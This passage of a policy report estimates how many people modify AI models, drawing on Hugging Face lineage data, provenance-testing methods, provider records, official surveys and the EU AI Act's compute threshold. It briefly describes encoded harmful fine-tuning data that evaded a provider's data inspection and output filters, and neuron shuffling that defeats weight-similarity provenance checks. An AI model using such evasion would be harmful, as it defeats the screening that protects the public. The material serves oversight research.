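Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs of models and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98 per cent of them, about 48,000 pairs. The changes are mostly towards fewer restrictions. Gemma's licence is most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with none of Gemma's restrictions on use. Licences that forbid commercial use tend to be replaced by ones that allow it.

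Laufer and colleagues checked whether this was a real trend by looking for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best fitted the direction of the changes. If the changes were random, even the best ordering should fit only about half of them. Their ordering fits 84 per cent, with mostly commercial or restrictive licences at the start and permissive or "copyleft" (requiring derivatives to stay open) licences at the end.

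They conclude that pressure to be open outweighs fear of legal enforcement. That is plausible, but the data can't show how many of the 48,000 changes broke the parent's terms. A modifier may have permission to relicense, or may mean the new licence to cover only an adapter they trained. Others may pick the most familiar licence from a menu. Whatever the reason, the next person in the chain sees a model labelled with a licence that allows nearly anything, so the original developer can't rely on distant modifiers learning its restrictions from the licence.

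Documentation also gets thinner as models are modified. About 67 per cent of the 1.86 million models had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. Cards are most often missing from models with no recorded relatives. Almost every model in a family has one, but a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found such phrases only among fine-tunes and adapters, and suspect that they come from the software people use to make these models.

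Training software that writes model cards automatically can record its own settings more reliably than a person would, and it may fill in the parent model's name when the modifier would have forgotten. But the software has no information about why someone made the model or whether anyone tested its safeguards, which is most of what a regulator would want to read.

Information about training data has also become scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models whose developers disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 per cent by 2025. The share of downloads going to models with no documented licence rose from 17 to 31 per cent over roughly the same period. Both series cover original models as well as derivatives, and because they measure downloads, both could worsen if a few poorly documented models became popular,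 even if modifiers hadn't changed their habits.

### The counts in 2026

Hugging Face began tracking upload dates in March 2022. Its hub took more than 1,000 days from then to reach one million models and another 335 to reach two million, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). In its spring 2026 survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and said they increasingly make derivatives instead of only using other people's models. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of that year, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the company's summer survey. The number had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a similar article on the autumn survey.

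The most popular parent is now Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. The summer figure was 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. By the autumn there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, which is about consistent with the summer's daily rate.

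Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. This looks hard to reconcile with the other figures. The hub gained about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026, so 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day made up only 7 or 8 per cent of the growth.

The two percentages measure different things. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models and count a derivative only if its tag names one of them as the parent and it has more than five downloads. They leave out copies that merely repackage a model to run on a home computer. Their denominator therefore excludes image models, models trained from scratch, derivatives of less prominent models and everything without a tag. Their percentage is the better measure of which language models people choose to build on. The excluded models also matter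 to a regulator trying to find modifiers, and they account for most of the hub's growth.

Even with these filters, the data need checking by hand. Lambert and Brand's series has an odd jump in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam that had collected enough downloads to pass the filters.

In the summer survey, 1.5 per cent of model repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, while 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total. A regulator could therefore cover nearly everything people download by testing about 44,000 models (1.5 per cent of 2.96 million), which would be expensive but possible.

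Using download counts to choose which models to test would mean testing many of no interest. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads where the size is known. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). One small model that helps search engines compare sentences received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Downloads on that scale come from software that fetches the same file repeatedly, and they are little help in finding dangerous modifications.

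Hugging Face's own figures are sometimes inconsistent. Its spring survey put about half of all models below 200 downloads, while its summer survey put 85.6 per cent below that number. Rapid growth can't explain the difference. In the summer, the other 14.4 per cent of the 2.96 million models came to about 426,000, only half of the 851,000 that Longpre and colleagues had found with at least 200 downloads a year earlier. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of those models, the surveys must count downloads differently.

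The spring survey also reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes the same percentage to 2,875 models, which are all those that ranked in the top 200 in any week since June 2020. The spring figure is probably a misreading of that result. Downloads are concentrated either way, but monitoring 200 models would probably cover less than half of all downloads.

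AI agents have started to add to the counts. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on the hub, according to 凤凰网. That share includes datasets and small applications as well as models, and excludes agents that don't identify themselves. Agents also download files. Among the coding agents that Hugging Face could identify, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8 per cent of traffic in April, 6.4 per cent in May and 44.4 per cent in July, according to The AI Wire. A few heavy users or a change in labelling may explain such large swings.

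People's time used to limit the number of uploads. A person who asks an agent to try 50 versions of a fine-tune and publish each of them is still one modifier, but the hub gains 50 models. Agents could also let people who can't program modify models for the first time, which would increase the number of modifiers. Both changes would raise the count of repositories, so a rising count doesn't show which is happening.

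### Why a repository is not a modifier

Automation is only one reason a count of models is a bad guide to the number of people. According to HIIG, the University of Helsinki has uploaded by far the most models of any university because it publishes separate translation models for many combinations of languages. Despite the high count, a regulator would see only one organisation doing one kind of harmless work.

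Repackaged copies have a similar effect. GGUF, a common file format, lets people run language models on ordinary computers. The summer survey found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Qwen's own team had published 54 of them. If the survey's total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives includes these conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it. Many will be near-duplicates, because several people convert the same popular model at several levels of precision.

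Accounts aren't people either. One person can open several, and a company with hundreds of engineers may publish everything through one.

Other gaps make the count too low. A census covers only public models. According to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, by 龙, half of the Fortune 500 keep their own private or open models on Hugging Face. Nobody outside Hugging Face can see how many of the private ones are modified. Many more modified models never leave a company's own servers. Some modifiers use other hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Longpre and colleagues also included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their count leaves out models that the maker or the hub had removed, along with those models' past downloads. Some of the models that hubs remove are harmful, and regulators would most like to study those.

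The family graphs described above can miss undeclared parents because they all rely on modifiers or their software to fill in a tag. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that many models may be related without a recorded link. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to identify the parents of the 2,875 most popular models, along with other details that the hub's records often lack. Doing the same for 3 million models would be impractical. A missing tag may be an oversight, but a modifier may also want to hide a breach of the licence or, like the coding company Cursor, have commercial reasons for not naming the model a product is built on.

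### From models to a number of modifiers

A rough calculation shows how much these problems matter. Let an active modifier be a person or organisation that changed someone else's model in the past year, whether or not they published the result. Start with R, the number of models added to the hub in a year, and multiply by d, the share that are derivatives. Dividing by k, the average number of derivatives that each active publisher uploads in a year, gives the number of publishers. Multiplying by h, the ratio of all modifiers to those who publish on the hub, gives the total:

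**Active modifiers = (R × d ÷ k) × h**

Only R comes from a reasonably direct count. The hub gained 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026, or about 910,000 a year at the same rate. Laufer and colleagues found 320,065 parent-child pairs, about 17 for every 100 models then on the hub. This is a rough floor for d, because undeclared derivatives would raise the share. The values of k and h in the table are assumptions.

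| Quantity | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, models added in a year | 910,000 | 910,000 | Growth from January to July 2026 |
| d, share that are derivatives | 20% | 60% | Declared links suggest a minimum; the rest is assumed |
| k, derivatives per publisher | 20 | 3 | Assumed |
| Publishers on the hub | 9,100 | 182,000 | R × d ÷ k |
| h, all modifiers per publisher | 1.5 | 5 | Assumed |
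| **Active modifiers** | **about 14,000** | **910,000** | |

The high count is 67 times the low one. If a duty cost each modifier $200, as in the earlier example, the total cost would be between $2.7 million and $182 million a year. The low count is not far from the "thousands" of modifiers that Williams and colleagues estimated in 2025, but the hub's records don't rule out a number many times larger.

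The biggest source of uncertainty is k, the number of derivatives per publisher, which alone accounts for a factor of almost seven. It should also be the easiest to reduce. Every model's name on Hugging Face includes the account that uploaded it, and Laufer and colleagues have published their dataset. An analyst could select the models with a declared parent, group them by account and count the accounts active in a given year. Grouping the models would also show how much of the total comes from a few accounts with thousands of uploads each. If publishers upload six derivatives a year on average, the range would narrow to about 46,000 to 455,000.

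The analyst would still have to decide which publishers to include. Leaving out accounts that only convert file formats would lower the count and probably bring it closer to the number of people whose changes could affect safety. Someone could also search the hub for variants built for particular harmful uses. Neither method would reveal much about h, because people who never publish a model leave no trace on a hub. Estimating h requires asking those people or the companies whose computers they use.

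### Finding a parent that nobody declared

The share of derivatives, d, is uncertain mainly because of missing tags. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a model's resemblance to another can be evidence of its parentage even without a tag. Researchers test for this resemblance mainly by comparing the models' weights or their outputs.

A weight test requires the files of both models. The simplest version measures how similar matching matrices from the two models are, for example by their cosine, which is 1 if the matrices are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the parent's matrix is W and fine-tuning changes it by D, the child's matrix is W + D. When D is a tenth the size of W and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. If longer training made D as large as W, the cosine would still be 0.71.

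Unrelated models score far lower. Developers start training from random numbers, so corresponding weights in two models that started separately should be nearly uncorrelated. The cosine between two random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices is typically about 0.0002 above or below zero. A shared origin therefore remains easy to detect even after a great deal of further training, at least if nobody has tried to hide it.

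Modifications made with adapters are even easier to trace. If a modifier has added a rank-16 LoRA adapter to the original weights, subtracting the true parent's matrix from the child's leaves a matrix of rank 16 or less, apart from rounding errors. Subtracting any other model's matrix doesn't produce such a low rank. A tester can therefore identify both the parent and the method the modifier used.

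A modifier can defeat the simple comparison without retraining the model. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer of a neural network, and moving each unit's connections with it, leaves the model's outputs the same. But it changes the position of almost every weight in the layer, so the cosine drops to nearly zero.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a statistical test. If two models were trained separately, the order of the units in one has nothing to do with the order in the other, so shuffling the units in one shouldn't affect how similar the models look. The tester makes many shuffled copies of the second model and compares each with the first. If the models were trained separately, the chance that the original second model is more similar to the first than all of 99 shuffled copies is 1 in 100. Using more copies, or combining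 evidence from many layers, can make this chance much smaller.

On 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models, these tests correctly identified every related pair, and they remained effective when one model had been trained much further. The version that gives exact probabilities assumes that nobody has deliberately rearranged the model. For cases where someone may have, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues offer a second test, which matches units in the two models by how they respond to the same inputs. It can find a relationship even if someone has changed the architecture or retrained individual layers from scratch. They also used it to work out which parts of a large Llama model Meta had kept when cutting it down to make a smaller one. The second test does not give exact probabilities, although its scores behaved like exact probabilities in their experiments.

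An output test only requires sending prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and reading the answers, so it can work on a product whose weights are secret. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare how often the two models give the same output. Because all language models agree some of the time, they also compare the suspect with a set of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the others, they conclude that the suspect is derived from that parent.

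For example, suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts and records the next word that each model produces. The suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 620 of them and with the closest unrelated model on 480. The gap of 14 percentage points is more than six times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But it could also arise because the suspect and the possible parent were trained on much the same data, or because one was trained from scratch on the other's answers. The result is reliable only if the unrelated models are well chosen.

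In experiments on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the derivatives that the output test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all derivatives. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open-weight models now have. Further training is a bigger problem for this test than for a comparison of weights. For example, training a model to answer only in legal French changes nearly all of its outputs but may hardly move most of its weights. An output test is more likely to miss a derivative whose behaviour has changed a lot, and large changes in behaviour are often the ones a regulator cares about.

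Neither kind of test shows by itself which of two similar models is the parent. Both may instead descend from a third model, which may not be public. Upload dates help, but a modifier can publish a child before its parent appears on the hub. A merged model has several parents and resembles each of them less closely.

False matches would be a problem here, as false alarms are for safety screening. Comparing 3 million models with each of the 1,500 prominent ones that Lambert and Brand track would take 4.5 billion comparisons. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a census would record 4,500 false family links. At one in a thousand, it would record 4.5 million, more than the number of models. A tester would first rule out most pairs by reading each model's configuration file, which gives the number of layers and their sizes. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change these, so a simple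 weight comparison needs to cover only models of the same shape.

A hub is well placed to run a weight test on public models because it already holds the files. It could check each upload against a list of common parents and suggest the missing tag to the modifier, whether or not the law required it to. An outside researcher could start by testing a few thousand randomly chosen models that declare no parent. The proportion that turned out to be derivatives would give a much better estimate of d than the table's range of 20 to 60 per cent, and a few misclassified models would hardly affect it.

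## Surveys, provider records and official registers

People who modify a model without publishing it can still appear in other records. A company they pay to fine-tune the model has their account details and usually their data. Their employer may have answered a government survey about its software. In China, they may have to file with the authorities before offering a service to the public. These records cover many of the modifiers that hub counts miss, but the organisations holding them have seldom used them to count modifiers.

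### What a provider can see

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has each customer's billing name, the training data, a record of the job and the finished model. These companies often charge by the amount of text they process in training, and that amount is nearly enough to work out how much compute the job used. They can also test the finished model before the customer uses it.

The company may not understand the data even when it has access to it. In the GPT-4 experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, the researchers wrote the harmful training examples in a code, so each one looked innocent. This let them evade both an inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A billing name can also mislead, since a consultancy may fine-tune models for dozens of clients through one account.

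A cloud company that rents out bare machines sees little of what customers do with them, because the customer installs the software and can encrypt the files. The company knows who pays, which chips they rent, for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. If someone rents eight chips for ten hours, the company knows they used at most 80 chip-hours of computing, but it can't easily tell whether they were fine-tuning a model, training a small one from scratch or answering requests from the public. To find out, it would have to ask the customer or inspect the machine, which its contracts may forbid.

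Companies such as Thinking Machines, which fine-tune open-weight models for their customers, know which parent model each customer chose, even if the customer never declares it on a hub. Someone who modifies a model on their own graphics card does not appear in any of these records.

### What providers have published

Williams and colleagues cite figures showing that Azure OpenAI grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in March 2023 to more than 18,000 by mid-November. These figures are now three years old, and Microsoft didn't report how many of the customers had modified a model. The whole increase could have come from firms that added an unmodified chatbot to their websites. The number of modifiers would have been 180 if 1 per cent of the 18,000 had fine-tuned a model, and 3,600 if 20 per cent had.

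Later announcements also don't show how many customers fine-tune models. Microsoft said in May 2025 that more than 70,000 organisations used Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and OpenAI said that November that it had more than a million business customers. Google and Amazon also sell fine-tuning through their cloud platforms, but a count of their customers wouldn't show how many use it either.

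OpenAI came closer to counting modifiers in April 2024, when it announced that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service since the previous August. If 5,000 organisations had trained 300,000 models, for example, a count of models would overstate the number of modifiers sixtyfold. Most of those models were probably trial runs.

That October, OpenAI wrote that hundreds of thousands of developers had customised its models. An organisation may employ several developers and the service was growing, but a jump from thousands of organisations to hundreds of thousands of developers in six months suggests that OpenAI was also counting differently. Even the lower figure casts doubt on Williams and colleagues' estimate that modifiers worldwide number in the thousands. If thousands of organisations were already fine-tuning models through one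 company's service in 2024, the worldwide number is probably much higher.

### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is now shutting down the service that produced those figures. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from any organisation that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

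Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several smaller models.

OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. A customer who quoted the company's email in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that it was to save money. OpenAI recommended newer base models as replacements for the fine-tuned models with the October shutdown date. A customer who uses one of these unchanged stops being a modifier, or at least stops changing weights. Others may move to open-weight models on rented machines, where the provider can see much less. A fall in fine-tuning at OpenAI could therefore mean that fewer people modify models or that more of them do so where it is harder to observe.

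To enforce the July cut-off, OpenAI had to identify every organisation that had used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The number of these organisations is roughly the number of active modifiers on its service, and a regulator could ask for it without seeing anyone's training data. OpenAI didn't publish the number with its notice.

### What European firms report

The European Union has a large official survey that covers modification. Each year, national statistical offices ask firms with at least ten workers about their use of information technology, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines the answers. In 2021 the national offices surveyed 148,000 of the 1.5 million firms in scope. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 8 per cent of firms used some form of AI that year. Of the firms using AI, 53 per cent had bought ready-to-use commercial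 software, and 38 per cent used AI that an outside supplier had developed or modified for them. Employees had modified commercial AI software at 28 per cent of these firms and open-source AI at 22 per cent.

Firms could choose several answers, so the percentages overlap. Eight per cent of 1.5 million is 120,000 firms. Between about 34,000 and 60,000 firms modified AI with their own staff. The number is lowest if every firm that modified open-source AI also modified commercial AI, and highest if no firm did both.

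Large firms were more likely to modify AI, but more small firms did so. Among firms that used AI, 39 per cent of large firms (at least 250 workers) had employees who modified commercial AI, compared with 25 per cent of small firms (10 to 49 workers). Small firms make up about 83 per cent of all firms in the survey, and 6 per cent of them used AI, so about 19,000 small firms modified commercial AI. The same calculation gives about 5,000 large firms. A duty that covered only large firms would have missed most of the firms that modified AI.

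The differences between industries are larger. A quarter of firms in information and communication used AI, and 44 per cent of those had modified open-source AI. That is about 11 per cent of all firms in the sector, compared with less than 2 per cent across the whole survey. A government that wanted to interview firms that modify AI could start with this sector.

Sampling error is a minor problem. If AI users were as common in the sample as in the population, about 11,800 of them answered, so the 22 per cent figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way. It's harder to judge whether firms that didn't reply differed from those that did, because Eurostat's article gives the number of firms surveyed but not the response rate.

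A bigger problem is that few of these firms can have been modifying foundation models. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and only 1 per cent of firms used AI to generate written or spoken language. Firms that used AI most often used it for computer security. A factory that adjusted software for spotting faulty parts would have counted as modifying AI. Most proposals would also treat the suppliers as the modifiers, rather than the 38 per cent of firms that relied on them, and one supplier may have served many of those firms.

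National figures can differ widely from the European average. In one of these surveys, Spain's statistical office, INE, found that employees had modified commercial AI at 17.23 per cent of firms using AI and open-source AI at 21.66 per cent. Among the largest firms, the figures were 30.57 per cent for commercial AI and 28.78 per cent for open-source AI.

### The question in 2026

The survey still covers modification, but with a different question. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) makes that question mandatory in the 2026 survey in every member state. Firms that use AI first report how they got it: from their own developers, from outside developers, as open-source software or as closed-source software. Those that chose open-source or closed-source software then answer a single question about modification.

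Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) includes a yes-or-no question on whether an enterprise's own employees, affiliated firms or external providers have modified its AI software. The form gives OpenLLaMA as an example of open-source software and ChatGPT as an example of closed-source software. It defines modification as changing or adjusting software to meet specific needs or improve how it works, "e.g. adding functions, changing algorithms, setting parameters".

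This definition is much broader than fine-tuning. An office manager who changes ChatGPT's settings so that it answers in Norwegian could reasonably tick yes. But a firm that has fine-tuned Llama might regard the result as software its own employees developed, and if it ticks only that box, it is not asked about modification. The yes answers will therefore include many firms that have never changed a model's weights and leave out some that have.

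The new question also loses detail. In 2021 Eurostat could separate commercial from open-source software, and changes made by a firm's own staff from work by suppliers. One yes-or-no answer now covers all of these, so the results can't show how many firms adapt open-weight models, which their original developers can't monitor. Statisticians also can't compare the new answers with those from 2021 to find a trend. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the European Union* (Ionașcu, 2025) found that the questions had already changed across the 2021, 2023 and 2024 surveys. Eurostat collected no data on firms' use of AI in 2022.

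The Irish version, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), uses the same definition. It is a statutory survey, and it lets firms answer that they don't know how they acquired their AI. That option is sensible, since the person who fills in the form may work in accounts and not know what the engineers did. A firm that ticks only that box skips the question about modification.

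### Who is missing from the survey

The survey excludes firms with fewer than ten workers, which make up a large part of the economy in several member states, according to GLOBSEC US Foundation's *GeoTech Tech Uptake Tracker* (2026). A start-up of five engineers may therefore fine-tune models every day without being surveyed. GLOBSEC US Foundation also notes that firms report only whether they use an AI tool, not how much they use it or how deeply it is built into their work.

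The survey also omits some industries. The 2021 survey covered manufacturing, retail, construction, professional services and several other sectors, but not health care or education. It stopped covering banks, insurers and related financial firms in 2014, according to Eurostat's description of its methods. Hospitals, universities and banks all have specialised data and good reasons to adapt a model to it. The survey excludes individuals too, including the hobbyists who publish much of what appears on Hugging Face.

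The proportion of firms using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal. Ionașcu reports that 5 per cent of the 1.54 million firms in scope used AI to generate language in 2024. That is about 77,000 firms, and they are the most likely to be using foundation models.

If the share of those 77,000 firms whose employees modified their AI software was the same as among firms using AI in 2021, between 22,000 and 39,000 of them did so. The true number could be lower, because firms that adopted AI later may be less likely to modify it. The estimate from the hub data was 14,000 to 910,000 active modifiers worldwide. If "modified" meant fine-tuned, the European figure alone would rule out the bottom of that range. But if only one in ten of the firms that modified their software had changed a model's weights, the European figure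 would be 2,200 to 3,900, which is compatible with the whole range.

### Staff, skills and money

Official surveys collect much of the information a regulator needs to judge whether modifiers have the resources to comply with a duty. The 2026 European survey covers each firm's number of workers and turnover, whether it employs IT specialists, and whether it had trouble recruiting them. A statistical office could compare the firms that reported modifying AI with those that didn't. If it found, for example, that a third of modifiers had no IT specialists, that would be a strong argument against a duty that required safety testing. The office could make this comparison without adding survey questions, but it would need permission to analyse individual firms' answers.

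Firms' spending on modification is harder to find. The Central Statistics Office asks Irish firms for the total cost of their cloud services in 2025. That total includes email, file storage and accounting software, so it gives only an upper limit on what a firm spent renting machines to fine-tune models. A firm's turnover is an even weaker guide, because a multinational may have just one employee adapting a model for an afternoon.

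Britain has better figures on AI companies' revenue, but worse ones on who modifies models. The British government's AI sector study for 2024 counted more than 5,800 AI companies, with about 86,000 employees and £24 billion in AI-related revenue. The average company had about 15 employees and £4 million in AI-related revenue, though a few large firms probably raise both averages. The study covers companies that sell AI products or services, whether they train their own models, adapt other people's or use them unchanged. It leaves out, for example, a law firm that fine-tunes a model for its own staff.

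The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million firms, far more than the European survey. It also includes firms with fewer than five employees, which the European survey does not. In 2023 and early 2024, the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The proportion answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. Firms answered yes whether they had fine-tuned their own model or used a chatbot to write an advertisement. The survey tracks the spread of AI well, and adding a question about fine-tuning would reach the small firms that Eurostat misses.

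### China's two lists

China publishes the names of many companies that build on other people's models. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. If the service directly calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company can instead register with the regulator's local office, which is a lighter procedure. By the end of 2024, companies had filed 302 services and registered 105, and both lists have grown since.

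Each entry on the list of filed services gives the service's name, the company, its province and the date. A regulator can use it to find a company, but not to learn the company's size or what it did to the model. A registered service must also display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so a regulator can reliably trace the service back one step, to that model. On Hugging Face, by contrast, people who upload modified models can leave the base model blank.

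A company can register a service in China without having modified a model, so the split between 105 registered services and 302 filed ones doesn't reliably separate modifiers from original developers. A registered company may call someone else's model through an API, add its own logo and change nothing else. Others build search tools or agents around the model, which makes them modifiers only under a broad definition such as Williams and colleagues'.

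Companies that change a model's weights may have to file the result as a separate service, because they are no longer just calling the filed model. Some of the 302 filed services are therefore probably fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, but the list doesn't mark them. Companies that modify models may be on both lists, and neither list shows how many there are.

The rules also exempt organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public, so a Chinese bank that fine-tunes Qwen for its own analysts needn't appear on either list. China's lists therefore miss many of the same private modifiers that the hubs miss, even though the law compels companies to file.

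### What the records add up to

The table lists what each source shows about the number of modifiers, their resources and their activity. The European estimates for 2021 come from the calculation above.

| Source | Number | Resources | Activity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Thousands of organisations by April 2024 | Nothing published | Hundreds of thousands of models trained | No current count; new jobs end in January 2027 |
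| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | More than 18,000 customers in late 2023 | Nothing published | Nothing on modification | Share of customers who modify models |
| Companies renting out bare machines | Nothing on modifiers | Could report chips and hours for each customer | Can't easily tell fine-tuning from other work | What customers do with the machines |
| Eurostat, 2021 survey | About 34,000 to 60,000 firms modified AI with their own staff | Size and industry | Commercial and open-source software counted separately | Little of it concerned foundation models |
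| European survey, 2026 | One yes-or-no question on modification | Workers, turnover, technical specialists | Fine-tuning mixed with changes to settings | Small firms, banks, hospitals, universities, individuals |
| US Census Bureau survey | Firms using AI, not modifiers | Size and industry | Use in the past two weeks | No separate answer for modification |
| British AI sector study, 2024 | More than 5,800 AI companies, not all modifiers | About 86,000 employees and £24 billion in revenue | AI products and services sold | Firms that modify models only for their own use |
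| China's lists | 302 filed and 105 registered services at the end of 2024 | Company name and province only | Registered services name the model they use | Internal use; which filed models are derivatives |

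## How much compute modifiers use, and who crosses the legal line

The European Union is unusual in having a test for when a modifier takes on an original developer's duties. The test is based on compute, which outsiders can often estimate without the modifier's help. The Commission expected few modifiers to meet the test, but by March 2026 Cursor was a strong candidate because of its coding model Composer 2.

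### The European rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

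Few modifiers could judge for themselves which changes are significant, so the Commission added the one-third rule as an indicator. Under this rule, a change counts as significant if it took more than a third of the original training compute.

Some modifiers don't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. If that model has systemic risk, they should compare their own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, they should use a third of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP.

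These fallbacks are usually stricter than the main rule. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before becoming a provider, while one who doesn't know can use only 3.3 × 10²⁴, about fifty times less. Modifiers therefore have good reason to find out the original figure, and a developer that keeps it secret makes heavy modification legally riskier for everyone else.

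A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the change. The required copyright policy and public summary of training content also cover only the data the modifier added. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Modifiers who release their model free of charge under an open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary. None of this relief applies if the modified model has systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

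The rule also doesn't cover every modifier who uses enough compute. A company that keeps a modified model for internal use has to comply only if the model affects people's rights or is essential to a service the company sells. When a customer uses a fine-tuning service, the Commission says control over the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier. The customer never holds the weights, so the law may treat the company that runs the service as the modifier.

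### How many modifiers the Commission expected

The Commission first proposed a much lower threshold. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) would have treated a modifier as a provider once it had used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. That would take about 1,900 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, and would cost less than $6,000 if each chip rented for $3 an hour.

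The final rule is far more lenient towards people who modify large models. Meta's language model Llama 2, released in 2023, has a version with 70 billion parameters (weights). A third of that version's training compute is about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost roughly $470,000 to rent at the same price.

Even under the draft, the Commission thought few modifiers would become providers. Its AI Office assumed that "few or no modifications" met a separate, higher threshold for systemic risk, and that no modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk. In the final text, the Commission again expected few modifications to meet the criterion currently, but called it "primarily forward-looking" because the number could grow as modifiers use more compute. The Commission didn't publish the data behind this expectation or estimate how many modifications would qualify.

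The European Commission promised to review the guidelines as soon as experience, technology or the market makes this necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It didn't set a date or say how many modifiers would have to cross the line before it acted. In April 2026 its help desk for the Act still gave the rule in its original form, and in May its download page still offered the July 2025 text. No later revision is publicly known.

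### Working out the compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most large language models, training compute is roughly

**Compute = 6 × parameters × tokens**

For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Someone who trains only an adapter can skip about two of these six.

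Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/67,000 of the threshold. A single H100 at half speed could do it in 14 minutes. The original model's training compute is also just under 10²³ FLOP, so the Commission wouldn't normally treat the model as general-purpose.

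If a modifier trains every weight, the parameter count is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The modifier then exceeds the one-third threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For this model, that is more than 667 billion tokens, far more text than most modifiers have.

Even fairly ambitious projects fall short of the threshold. Meditron, the medical model mentioned earlier, is Llama 2 trained further on about 48 billion tokens of mostly medical text. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the modification took 2.4 per cent of the original compute, about a fourteenth of the threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter version, that was 2 × 10²² FLOP. If Meditron's developers had released it commercially under the new rules, the April draft would have made them providers, but the final guidelines would not have.

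The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. It does so when the models differ only in their number of parameters, but not when developers trained them on different amounts of text. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it on another trillion tokens would use less than 3 per cent of the original compute, while doing the same to Llama 2 would use 50 per cent, well above the threshold. The rule is therefore becoming more lenient as developers train small models on ever more text.

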